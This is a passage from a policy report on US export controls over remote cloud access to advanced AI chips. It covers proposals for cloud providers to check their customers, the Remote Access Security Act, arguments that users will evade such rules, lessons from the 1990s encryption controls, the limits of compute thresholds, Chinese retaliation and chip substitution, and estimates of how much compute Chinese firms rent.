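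The provider would report to the government any customer that matched a high-risk profile. Warning signs include directors or owners with strong ties to a country of concern, large flows of data to or from that country, money of unclear origin, and orders far bigger than a leading model needs. The provider would keep its records and keep watching for use that did not fit the stated purpose. The government could order the provider to suspend a customer, and could fine the provider for ignoring the rules.

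The Sydney lease shows what these questions might reveal. Under the scheme, Datasection would have had to verify who owned NowNaw Japan, ask whom it was renting for, and consider how so small a company could pay for so large a contract. Datasection may have done all this privately, but it would have needed records to prove it.

Egan and Heim also draw warnings from banking. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act for more than a decade, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers learned to split payments to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring. A developer could likewise divide its work among several providers. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare customer information to catch this, although competition law might restrict such sharing.

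### What providers can do

Heim and colleagues broadened the proposal in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They compare compute providers to airlines, which check passengers' identities and keep records for the government. They give providers four roles: securing AI systems against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers tell them, and enforcing rules by withdrawing service. The table gives the paper's ratings of what providers could do in 2024.

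| Role | Task | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect models and data from opportunistic thieves | Feasible, if customers also take precautions |
| Securing | Protect them from well-resourced experts, such as state-backed hackers | Current measures insufficient |
| Record keeping | Store data about customers and their use of chips | Highly feasible |
| Verifying | Confirm who a large customer is | Likely feasible with a rigorous process |
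| Verifying | Tell large-scale training from inference | Likely feasible |
| Verifying | Estimate how much compute a large job used | Feasible |
| Verifying | Check the code or training data | Not possible without seeing them |
| Enforcing | Close a customer's account | Highly feasible |
| Enforcing | Stop a particular model from running | Not possible without seeing code or data |

These are informed judgements, based partly on providers' privacy policies and interviews with six providers, rather than results of a trial. Egan and Heim also worked on both of the 2024 papers, so the three papers develop one argument and are not independent findings.

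The ratings are highest for things providers already do to run their business. A provider has to count chip-hours to bill customers and be able to close the accounts of those who don't pay. Heim and colleagues consider billing data very difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify. Names, addresses and network locations are easier to fake, so a provider could know exactly how much compute a customer had used but misidentify the customer.

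### The argument from consistency

Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act argue that if a company may not buy a chip because of what it could do with it, it should not be able to do the same thing by renting one. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in a letter to the Senate, which people from three other organisations also signed, "Physical possession of advanced chips is no longer required to leverage their capabilities." FDD Action, which lobbies on national security, endorsed the bill in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) and asked for "the same rules as a physical shipment" and for customer checks by cloud providers.

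The letter's two examples are Tencent's reported access to 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips through Datasection and the use of rented Nvidia chips by iFlytek, a Chinese company under US sanctions for human rights violations. The letter describes the Tencent arrangement as lawful because Tencent did not own the chips. Nine months later, BIS claimed that some rentals of this kind had needed a licence since 2023.

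ARI also gives a reason to look beyond blacklisted companies, citing a Georgetown University study of thousands of AI contracts with the Chinese military. Nearly three-quarters of the suppliers in the study were civilian firms without state ownership ties. If those contracts are representative, a licence requirement that covers only companies on the Entity List, as Egan and Heim proposed, would probably miss many of the military's AI suppliers.

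The two arguments partly conflict. Advocates of consistency want to treat a rental like a sale because the customer gets the same computing power, while Egan and Heim want to treat it differently because the customer can later lose access to it. The bill would allow either approach, since it would give BIS the authority to control rentals without specifying how strictly to use it. BIS could refuse every large Chinese customer, or license most of them and monitor them.

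*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* (2026), a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), discusses how far that authority should extend. It distinguishes three kinds of cloud service. With *infrastructure*, the customer rents machines and installs its own software. With a *platform*, the provider manages the machines and the customer brings its data or model. With *software*, the customer uses a finished program, such as a chatbot.

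The Senate's version of the bill covers only infrastructure. IAPS points out that a company could still train a model on a managed platform, and recommends that the bill also cover platforms, including any service for developing, training, fine-tuning or operating an AI model. IAPS would limit the government's power to goods and technology on the Commerce Control List, the US list of sensitive items, because a wider definition could give the government control over ordinary online services.

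Software is the harder case. The House version appears to cover it, which would give BIS clear authority over who may use American hosted models. IAPS does not object to this in principle. It thinks explicit limits from Congress might be better than leaving the government to stretch older powers, as it may have done with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### What has become law

Governments have adopted parts of the 2023 and 2024 proposals, usually in a different form. The January 2026 rule on selling H200s to China, published in the Federal Register, requires applicants to list remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies have their headquarters there. The remote-access rule makes it standard for data centres abroad to ask who owns their customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises the companies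 that own, run, finance or supply such data centres to review their customers for ties to these places.

Egan and Heim proposed placing the duty to check directly on providers, starting with American ones. BIS instead enforces that duty mainly through the supply of chips, and leaves out the American data centres that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have covered. Heim and colleagues did foresee the use of chip supply as leverage, and discussed a "club" of countries that could buy the best chips if they supervised their providers.

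The threshold also differs, because Egan and Heim count the total work a customer's chips have done, whereas BIS counts only how fast the chips could work. Heim and colleagues recommended measuring both, because a high rate can reveal a customer that trains a model in stages at several providers and never reaches the threshold for total work at any of them.

Other proposals have not been adopted. The law firms' accounts of the remote-access rule mention no system for providers to compare customers, no licences for the providers themselves and no general duty to report suspicious customers. Malaysia may require some disclosure. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to declare their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

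### What the view has to assume

A provider that checks its customers may lose some of them, and a provider with a lease as large as Datasection's has little commercial reason to look for grounds to end it. Heim and colleagues worry most about AI developers that own their data centres or have close financial ties to their provider, because both sides then profit from a false report. They suggest inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and a register of advanced chips, which would let an inspector compare a provider's records with the hardware it had bought. Without some audit, the government has to rely on what the provider reports.

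The checks also assume that a determined customer cannot hide behind someone else. Egan and Heim expected new registers of company owners to make shell companies less useful, but accepted that some customers would keep disguising themselves because advanced AI is valuable. They thought investigators could manage because few customers rent at the largest scale. The BIS threshold makes that harder, since even a mid-sized start-up can afford to reach it, and a provider must examine every customer of that size to learn which have a Chinese parent.

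Lastly, the rules have to reach most of the world's large data centres. Egan and Heim estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres had enough power for a large training run, and that American technology companies owned most of them. They warned that if the United States acted alone, customers would gradually move to countries with looser checks. BIS can discourage this while those countries still want American chips.

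Even a few unsupervised providers might not be enough to train a leading model. Heim and colleagues reasoned that each new generation needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer staying below a threshold set just above current models would have to split the work among more than ten providers. Under the BIS limit, a Chinese company would have to divide 10,000 H100s among at least 14 unconnected sites, which would make training slow and awkward. Inference is much easier to divide, and Egan and Heim left it out of their scheme.

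## The view that users will get around the restrictions

Sceptics doubt that customer checks and licences will keep advanced AI from anyone who badly wants it. They expect a customer who meets a refusal to come back through another provider, another country or another name. In steps, the argument is:

1. Demand is strong. Companies and governments want advanced AI enough to pay extra and take legal risks for it.
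2. Some jurisdiction will supply it, because a country that does not enforce the restriction gains the business.
3. Networks make distance cheap. A customer can use a data centre on another continent almost as easily as one across town.
4. Customers can conceal who they are.
5. So a restriction in one place changes the route people take and leaves the amount of use about the same.

There is good evidence of demand for remote access and of suppliers willing to provide it. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. He also thinks strict checks could push some foreign data centres towards Chinese chips, though Chinese suppliers currently have few to export.

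Distance hardly matters to a customer who leases a whole cluster. It matters more when a developer splits one training run between sites, but less than it used to. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether the method can keep up with the largest models. Some customers don't need concealment. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*, OpenAI and Google reportedly served Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which was legal.

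Step 5 does not follow from the other four. A determined customer may find a distant provider and a way to hide, but still get fewer chips, later and at a higher price. Use stays the same only if the new route costs about the same as the old one and can supply as much computing power.

### Who holds the view

Milton Mueller, a professor at Georgia Tech, holds the most sweeping version of this view. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that "AI" is just a label for applications of computing, so governing it would mean governing chips, networks, data and software together. He adds that "no single state has supreme authority over the entire ecosystem". Ansari considers this the strongest sceptical position and thinks supporters of compute governance have to answer it.

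In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that "any nonproliferation regime for AI would face constant erosion", because rivals can match the best models within months. They accept chip controls as a modest way to protect a lead in innovation, but object to relying on them to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. They would rather put the effort into defences, such as finding software flaws in hospitals and power grids before attackers do.

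Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, fears that control will drive AI development "into the dark", where governments know less about it than before. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he compares this to the "War on Drugs".

Others object specifically to controls on models. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that has long defended the right to publish software, wrote that such controls threaten people's rights "without making us any safer". It pointed out that other developers were already closing the gap. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, also thinks the order was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available. This argument may be right about hosted models, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a Chinese company can quietly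 replace 10,000 rented chips.

### Some users, most users, or the ones that matter

People who say that "users will get around it" may mean that some users will, that most will, or that the ones the government worries about will. Some almost certainly will, just as some people evade every tax, but that is weak evidence that the restrictions can't be enforced.

Whether the restrictions mostly fail depends on whether one counts customers or computing power. Suppose 100 start-ups each rent 500 H100s and one large company rents 100,000. A rule that stops only the large company leaves 99% of the customers unaffected but removes two-thirds of the computing power (100,000 of 150,000 chips).

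Which users a government must stop depends on the purpose of the rule. To slow the training of leading models, it has to stop a few very large renters. Tan notes that the roughly 2,300 chips INF Tech accessed through Jakarta were enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. If the rule is meant to prevent a cyberattack, it may fail if even one user with one account gets around it.

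The users with the strongest motives may also be the best at hiding. Ansari sorts evaders into commercial firms, well-resourced groups in permissive countries, and states. He focuses mainly on chip tampering, but the same order probably applies to disguise. A rule could then stop an ordinary start-up but miss an intelligence service, and so fail at its purpose if it was meant to stop intelligence services.

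### What a leaky rule costs

A simple calculation shows how a rule can work even when people evade it. Let *P* be the price of renting openly, *m* the extra cost of a hidden route, *q* the chance that someone discovers the customer and cuts it off, and *L* what the customer loses if that happens. The expected cost of evading the rule is then:

*P* + *m* + *qL*

This example uses Tan's figure for Tencent's Japanese deal, $1.2 billion for 15,000 chips, as *P*. The other figures are invented. If intermediaries and a wary provider add $300 million, and there is a 20% chance of losing $500 million in prepaid fees and interrupted work, the expected cost is 1.2 + 0.3 + (0.2 × 0.5) = $1.6 billion.

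If leasing 15,000 chips despite the restrictions costs $1.6 billion, a company that values the lease at $2 billion will still go ahead, but one that values it at $1.4 billion will give up. If costs scale with the number of chips, a company that can spend only $1.2 billion gets about 11,250. A training run that would have taken 90 days then takes 120, even if nobody catches the company.

A premium of $300 million compensates the provider for a 20% chance of losing up to $1.5 billion. A large cloud company that expects to buy American chips for years has more than that at stake. A small firm with a single tenant may not, so it is more likely to host a hidden customer.

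The result is very different when hiding costs almost nothing. Suppose a $20 monthly account on a hosted model is worth $100 to a user in an excluded country. Disguising the account adds $5, and the developer closes one disguised account in ten each month, for an expected loss of $2. The user's net benefit falls only from $80 to $73, while someone who obeys the rule gets nothing, so the restriction burdens almost only those who comply.

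Restrictions can also block permitted users. The June 2026 order barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, but Cody notes that the company could not filter users by nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone, including Americans.

Ansari proposes that a control on commercial firms and non-state groups is strong enough if evading it costs more than complying. That seems a fair test for a customer who can comply by paying a fee or filing a report. But a company that cannot get a licence can comply only by going without the computing power, so evasion has to cost more than that power is worth to it, which is a much harder standard to meet.

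### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Several of these critics cite the American controls on encryption software. The strength of encryption depends largely on the length of its key, a secret number, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper must try. The government classed encryption products as munitions until 1996. According to *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), the government usually refused licences for software with keys longer than 40 bits, with some leniency for uses such as banking.

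A 40-bit key allows about a trillion possibilities. According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000), a personal computer in 1992 could try them all in about a month. The same machine would have needed more than 5,000 years for a 56-bit key. An export licence had to name the final customer, but software makers who sold through resellers often didn't know who that was. Chip sellers would face a similar difficulty.

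Strong encryption spread abroad despite American export controls. Phil Zimmermann wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and copies on American websites soon reached foreigners. The Justice Department investigated him for three years and brought no charges. MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read, and the government did not challenge it. When the engineer Phil Karn asked about exporting a different book, the State Department allowed it but restricted a floppy disk containing the same code.

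Much of the spread of encryption involved no evasion, because foreigners wrote their own programs. By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 500 foreign companies making or selling encryption products in nearly 70 countries. The products were about as good as American ones. This evidence supports the premise about willing suppliers much more than the one about concealment.

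The government relaxed the controls in stages. It moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's milder rules in 1996, freed 56-bit products in 1998 and dropped nearly all limits on retail products in January 2000. Leakage was only one reason. One study had projected that the controls would cost the American economy $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, and a majority of the House had sponsored a bill to lift them. Diffie and Landau add that online commerce needed strong encryption and that the military wanted to buy it in ordinary commercial software.

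They also write that the policy "succeeded for forty of those years", a point that people who call the episode a plain failure tend to leave out. Companies disliked making two versions of a product, so many sold the weak one to everybody, Americans included. The intelligence agencies wanted most of the world's traffic to stay readable, so they could tolerate evasion by a few thousand PGP users, but not strong encryption in every web browser. While encryption was rare, an encrypted message even stood out as worth recording.

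The controls largely hurt people who obeyed them. One civil-liberties lawyer told Congress that criminals and rogue governments could get the strongest encryption while ordinary people lacked it in the products they used. The New Indian Express' *Holding Fable embargo as mirror* similarly says that the controls "mostly handicapped American firms".

### Why chips are a different case

Once PGP was abroad, anyone could copy it for free and run it on an ordinary computer, so a single leak made it permanently available. An hour of chip time can be used only once, so a company that evades the remote-access rule this month has to do it again next month, and each time it needs a building, a power supply and a provider willing to take the risk. Foreign programmers could also replace American encryption with a few months' work, while replacing Nvidia's chips requires some of the most difficult manufacturing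 in the world.

Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods. This counts against controls on models and, if anything, in favour of controls on chips. A model with open weights is quite similar to PGP, the encryption software. A hosted model falls between software and physical goods, since users can reach it from anywhere but cannot download it.

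Kapoor and Narayanan would object that chips are the wrong bottleneck. They argue that nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent. Sastry and colleagues disagree and compare compute to uranium. Each side has a point about a different activity. Training a leading model takes scarce hardware, but a person who wants to misuse one can often wait a few months for a similar model to become publicly available.

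### Doing more with less computing

A limit on computing power can also lose its effect without anyone evading it, if developers learn to train capable models with less of it. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) was an early argument against rules that single out models by the number of operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act sets such a threshold at 10^25 operations. Hooker called these thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and found no clear justification for the numbers.

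One of her examples is Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters that easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Parameter count is only a rough guide to training compute, because a small model can train on more text, but she found many cases of smaller models outperforming larger ones. She attributed much of the improvement to better data and methods, and recommended a threshold that changes each year with the models released, used alongside other measures of risk.

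According to Ball, if a government leaves a threshold unchanged, more developers will cross it as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. If the government raises the threshold, Ball argues, models as capable as last year's will fall below it. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, he adds that thresholds give developers another reason to economise on computing power, and that export controls have given Chinese companies the same incentive.

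Developers can also use more computing power when a model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, uses a rule of thumb in which running a model with ten times as much computing improves performance about as much as training it with five times as much (10^0.7 ≈ 5). By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual computing would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26, well above either threshold. Ord cautions that many techniques stop helping long before that point, though developers were quickly finding better ones.

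Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), call thresholds "one tool among many" and want regulators to combine them with tests of what models can do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that until governments can evaluate models well, cost and compute may be the only workable proxies. Misjudging a model by these proxies does little harm if the rule only requires a developer to register, but more if the rule denies somebody a service.

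Part of this critique applies less to the remote-access rule, because BIS measures how fast the chips can work, whether they train a model or run one. Ord's trend strengthens such a rule, because it raises the number of chips needed to run a stolen or downloaded model at scale.

Better training methods do weaken a fixed limit on computing power. If they halve the computing needed for a given result each year, then in two years 758 H100s will do the work that takes about 3,000 today. But the largest developers benefit from the same methods and can apply them to far more chips. A fixed limit may therefore preserve their lead for some time, though it cannot keep any particular capability out of reach for long.

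## The view that remote access should stay open

Controls on rented computing could work as intended and still leave the United States worse off. Some who argue this have money at stake. In July 2026 Nvidia said the Remote Access Security Act could have "a material impact on our business", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access*. Others worry about intelligence, diplomacy or Chinese competition in chips. Tan sets out their arguments but does not fully share them, since he expects Washington will eventually need some restriction on cloud access if it wants to keep China from the most advanced AI. He suspects, though, that the government left rentals open on purpose. Under both Biden and Trump, BIS could have attached remote-use conditions to its chip export licences, but it held back until November 2026.

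### Dependence on American technology

Nvidia argues that broad access to its chips ties foreign developers to American technology. A company that rents Nvidia chips writes its software for them. Most AI programming tools support CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a developer that moves to Huawei's chips has to adapt its code to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Some evidence supports Nvidia's argument. Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Huawei's Ascend 910C outperforms those cards in most respects, but many Chinese developers prefer CUDA.

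Supporters of controls reply that rented chips give Chinese developers time to catch up with American models and then undercut them on price. They can add that Beijing is trying to end its dependence on American chips whatever Washington does. In September 2025 China's internet regulator barred ByteDance and other large companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D chip, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, as Crouse reported in *Huang 'Disappointed' as Chinese Government Restricts Use of Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). A year later about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were reportedly held in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports.

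Beijing can block chip imports, though, more easily than it can stop a Singapore subsidiary from renting chips in Malaysia. Renting may have kept Chinese developers on American software against their government's wishes, which would be a good reason to leave remote access open. But Tan concludes from similar facts that easy remote access is one reason Beijing feels it can do without imported chips, and that closing it would give Washington's decisions on chip sales more weight in negotiations.

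### A lever that works once

Another country's dependence on a government's cloud services is useful to that government mainly because it can threaten to cut them off. Tan describes cloud controls as a tool that could quickly reduce China's AI capacity if its development became more threatening, but that the United States can use "only once". After a cutoff, customers would look for replacements and might not return. A government that cut off access early would gain little and could no longer use the threat later.

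Waiting to cut off access weakens the threat if China builds its own chips. If a country rents a third of its computing power abroad, which is close to one forecast for China in 2027, a cutoff removes that third. If its domestic capacity doubles while its rentals stay the same, a cutoff removes only a fifth. The claim that a cutoff can be used only "once" also seems too strong, because BIS can grant or refuse licences case by case, so it can loosen a control and tighten it again. But it can't undo the investments that Chinese companies make in alternatives after the first shock.

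The remote-access rule has made the argument for waiting moot, at least for data centres abroad. Rush Doshi, who directed China policy on Biden's National Security Council, attributed the rule's timing to the controversy around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Huang had resigned days earlier after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive, and was reinstated on 23 November. If Doshi is right, domestic politics determined when Washington used its leverage. Washington still has some, because it can decide how many licences to grant and has not closed American data centres to Chinese customers.

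### What American agencies can see

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the country. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what their customers run, but Tan notes that they technically could. A Chinese company that trains its models on an American provider's machines might therefore reveal its progress. Tan calls the value of this intelligence an open question, and wants Congress to weigh it before ending Chinese companies' access.

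The intelligence argument is weaker for the rentals that Chinese companies have chosen. Tan thinks they probably prefer data centres in other countries because Washington can collect more intelligence in the United States. In the Sydney lease, a Japanese provider runs the machines in Australia, so a power over American cloud providers would seem to offer little. The argument therefore supports keeping American data centres open much better than keeping the whole market open.

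The rule now draws roughly that line by leaving out American data centres, though BIS may not have had intelligence in mind. Tan had predicted that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to consider American ones. If many of them move, American agencies may learn more than before. If they stay away despite a shortage of chips, they probably value secrecy more than the extra computing power, and the intelligence argument will be much weaker.

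### Retaliation with minerals

China has answered American technology controls by restricting exports of materials that American industry needs. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip restrictions, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Semiconductors, satellites and military equipment use these materials, and China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In April 2025, China added controls on seven rare earth elements after President Trump announced new tariffs.

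The case closest to cloud controls came that autumn. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its blacklists, through the Affiliates Rule, to any company at least half owned by companies already on them. China broadened its rare-earth restrictions the next month. Tan says American tariffs also contributed to that decision. The threat was serious in any case, because China makes 93% of the world's magnets and the American defence industry depends on them. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met at the end of October. BIS then suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, about six weeks after introducing it, as Swanson describes in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025), and China suspended many of its own measures.

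Fear of a repeat seems to have influenced American officials. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump suggested his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions on chip sales to a Singapore-based company to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals. Neither side was fully satisfied even before the rule, since American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly.

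The rule is now a test of this argument, and the first result favours the rule's supporters. The day after BIS released it, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. But a week later the ministry extended the suspension of its minerals ban. Beijing has reasons for restraint. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China needs to stop a "spiral" of export controls and that Trump is Xi's best hope of doing so. New controls on rare earths would put Xi's relationship with Trump at risk.

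But the extension lasts only until 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that it expires at roughly the same time as the tariff truce, which ends on 10 January, and that it leaves China's general licensing requirements in place. Washington has also announced plans for a 20% tariff on China. If Beijing restores the ban in January, it will be hard to tell how much rented chips had to do with the decision.

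### Whether Chinese chips can replace rented ones

Another objection is that controls create customers for China's own chipmakers. According to The Decoder, Huang argued in 2025 that export bans could strengthen Chinese AI by leading companies there to build their own infrastructure. American officials seem to have accepted part of this argument when they decided to allow H200 sales. *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that they hoped access to a good but older chip would slow China's push for chip independence.

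For rentals, the argument depends on how many Chinese chips a company could get instead. Tom's Hardware reports 2026 estimates of 1.6 million chips from Huawei, about 1 million from Alibaba and Baidu together, and 300,000 from Cambricon. With smaller makers, the total is at most 3.5 million, which is less than 70% of demand, since demand is far above 5 million. About a million of these chips come from factories outside China, so production inside the country covers less than half of demand. Chip counts also overstate the computing power Chinese suppliers can offer, because Huawei's best chips are still slower than Nvidia's.

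The prices Chinese companies pay for Nvidia equipment are further evidence that they cannot easily get enough good domestic chips. B300 equipment that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in October, and a server with eight H200s cost more than $900,000, about three times the price a year earlier.

In the short run, the substitution argument looks weak. Chinese chipmakers are limited by manufacturing capacity, so more demand will mostly raise their prices. A company that loses a rented cluster in Malaysia can't simply order the same computing power from Huawei. Legal imports won't replace it either. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, where it had earned $2.4 billion from them in the previous quarter, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

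The argument is stronger over several years, because high prices and assured customers help pay for new factories. The day after BIS released the rule, shares in the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC rose by as much as 9%, while shares in the AI developer MiniMax fell by up to 6.5%. Investors apparently expected the rule to help Chinese chipmakers and hurt Chinese AI companies. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told The Business Times that China's priority is to end its reliance on the United States within two to three years. The same rule also tightens controls on chip foundries and packaging firms, according to National Law Review, and this may slow China's effort.

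It is hard to say how much of China's investment the rule will cause. Beijing was already pressing companies to buy domestic chips and turning away Nvidia's, so it would probably have paid for many of the new factories even if rentals had stayed open. Judging the rule's effect would require knowing how much sooner the factories open because of it.

### Data centres that might switch

Data centres in other countries might also change suppliers. Chinese technology groups have been the biggest customers of data centres in Southeast Asia, and one Singapore-based group told the *Financial Times* that it is "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US". Nvidia had reportedly already told its cloud partners that, under new contracts, at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese firms. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but foreign cloud providers were alarmed. Udinmwen's *Nvidia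 targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026) quotes one reaction: "It will definitely hurt business".

The rule is far stricter than Nvidia's reported limit. Under the 51% instruction, a provider with 10,000 B300s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies. Under the rule, it can supply only 222 to a covered company before it needs a licence. Such a provider might be tempted to fill a new building with Chinese chips and keep its Chinese tenants. Tan worries that countries that turn away from American chips might also abandon American technical standards. He expects the market for data-centre space in the region to grow 42% faster than elsewhere.

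For now, few providers could do this on a large scale, because Chinese makers have almost nothing to spare for export. Providers would also face a legal risk, because in May 2025 the US Commerce Department issued guidance that treated the use of certain advanced Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend line, as a presumed violation of US export rules. China's Commerce Ministry called this an attempt at a global ban and warned that anyone who helped carry it out could be breaking Chinese law, according to SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore get into trouble with either government, depending on whether it used Huawei's chips or refused them.

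### The burden on everyone else

Most companies that rent AI chips have nothing to do with China, but their providers will have to check them too. Wise (2026) notes that cloud companies have based nearly twenty years of compliance work on BIS's older view of rentals. He was writing about the Remote Access Security Act, but the rule now disrupts that work for data centres abroad. Tan adds that BIS already struggles to police hardware shipments, so providers will have to do most of the checking, which will reduce their revenue.

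Lawful customers also give up some privacy. Under the rule, a bank in Jakarta that rents chips may have to explain its ownership to a provider, which then has to satisfy the company that sold it the servers. Customer lists are valuable, and the server seller may also supply the provider's competitors. Nvidia separately requires providers in Southeast Asia to accept its Fleet Intelligence tracking to become official cloud partners.

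The best reply is that checking who owns a customer reveals much less than inspecting the customer's work, and that a government can exempt small users. Tan suggests strict checks for companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, with audits when a renter passes a certain amount of compute. BIS has set such a threshold, but checking ownership won't always be enough to apply its rule. The exception for recommender systems and the restriction on training models for a covered company both depend on what the chips are being used for, so a provider that wants to be sure has to ask customers what they are working on and perhaps inspect the work.

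The privacy and intelligence arguments are also awkward to make together. The intelligence argument for open access depends on American agencies being able to learn what a Chinese developer is doing on an American cloud, but that same ability gives a German drug company reason to fear for its own secrets there. Cloud companies that object only to the cost of the checks avoid this problem, and they can still send BIS their figures while it takes comments on the rule.

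## How much restricted computing is reached by renting

Whether the remote-access rule is worthwhile depends partly on how much computing power Chinese companies were renting when BIS issued it. The rule burdens many data centres for a small gain if those companies rented little, but if they rented a lot, the controls on sales had missed much of their target. Cloud companies must know roughly what they rent to whom, but King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, knew of none that shared the total with the public or the US government. The newsletter ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what percentage of their compute served companies with Chinese headquarters, and none would say. Researchers have instead estimated the total from sales figures, news reports and satellite photographs, and their highest estimate is more than ten times their lowest.

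### Counting different chips in one unit

Most of the estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could perform as many operations per second. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, counts a B200 as 2.5 H100s. By BIS's measure it is about 2.3 (36,000 ÷ 15,832), but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

The conversion matters more for weak chips. Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the controls, but these amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. The unit slightly understates the H20's capability, because the chip can move data in and out of memory very quickly. According to ChinaTalk, it may be better than an H100 at running finished models, though much worse at training them.

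### The most that China could be renting

King puts Chinese rentals between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the number of chips sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025, as counted by the research institute Epoch AI, minus those that Chinese customers could not be renting.

| What King removes | H100-equivalents left |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet: all advanced AI chips sold | 20 million |
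| Chips sold to China or to companies that don't rent them out | 16 million |
| Chips that cloud companies set aside for leading American AI developers | 11 million |
| Part of a group of owners that Epoch AI labels "Other" | 9 million |

The remainder is large because the best-known AI companies do not use most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the total in operation at the end of 2025, or 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents. The "Other" group is hard to divide because it combines dozens of smaller cloud companies with computing projects that governments outside the United States support.

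Nine million is therefore the total available to rent. Chinese companies could be using all of it only if no one else, including banks, hospitals and start-ups, rented AI chips. The figure is useful as a ceiling but is almost no help in estimating the likely amount.

King's lower figure is the sum of what journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true amount is probably close to it, if the reports are accurate. That would mean Chinese companies rent about one in thirteen of the available chips. Any leases that reporters missed would make the true total higher, so it is slightly odd for a lower bound to also be the most likely value. But some reports describe clusters that were still under construction, which would make the true total lower.

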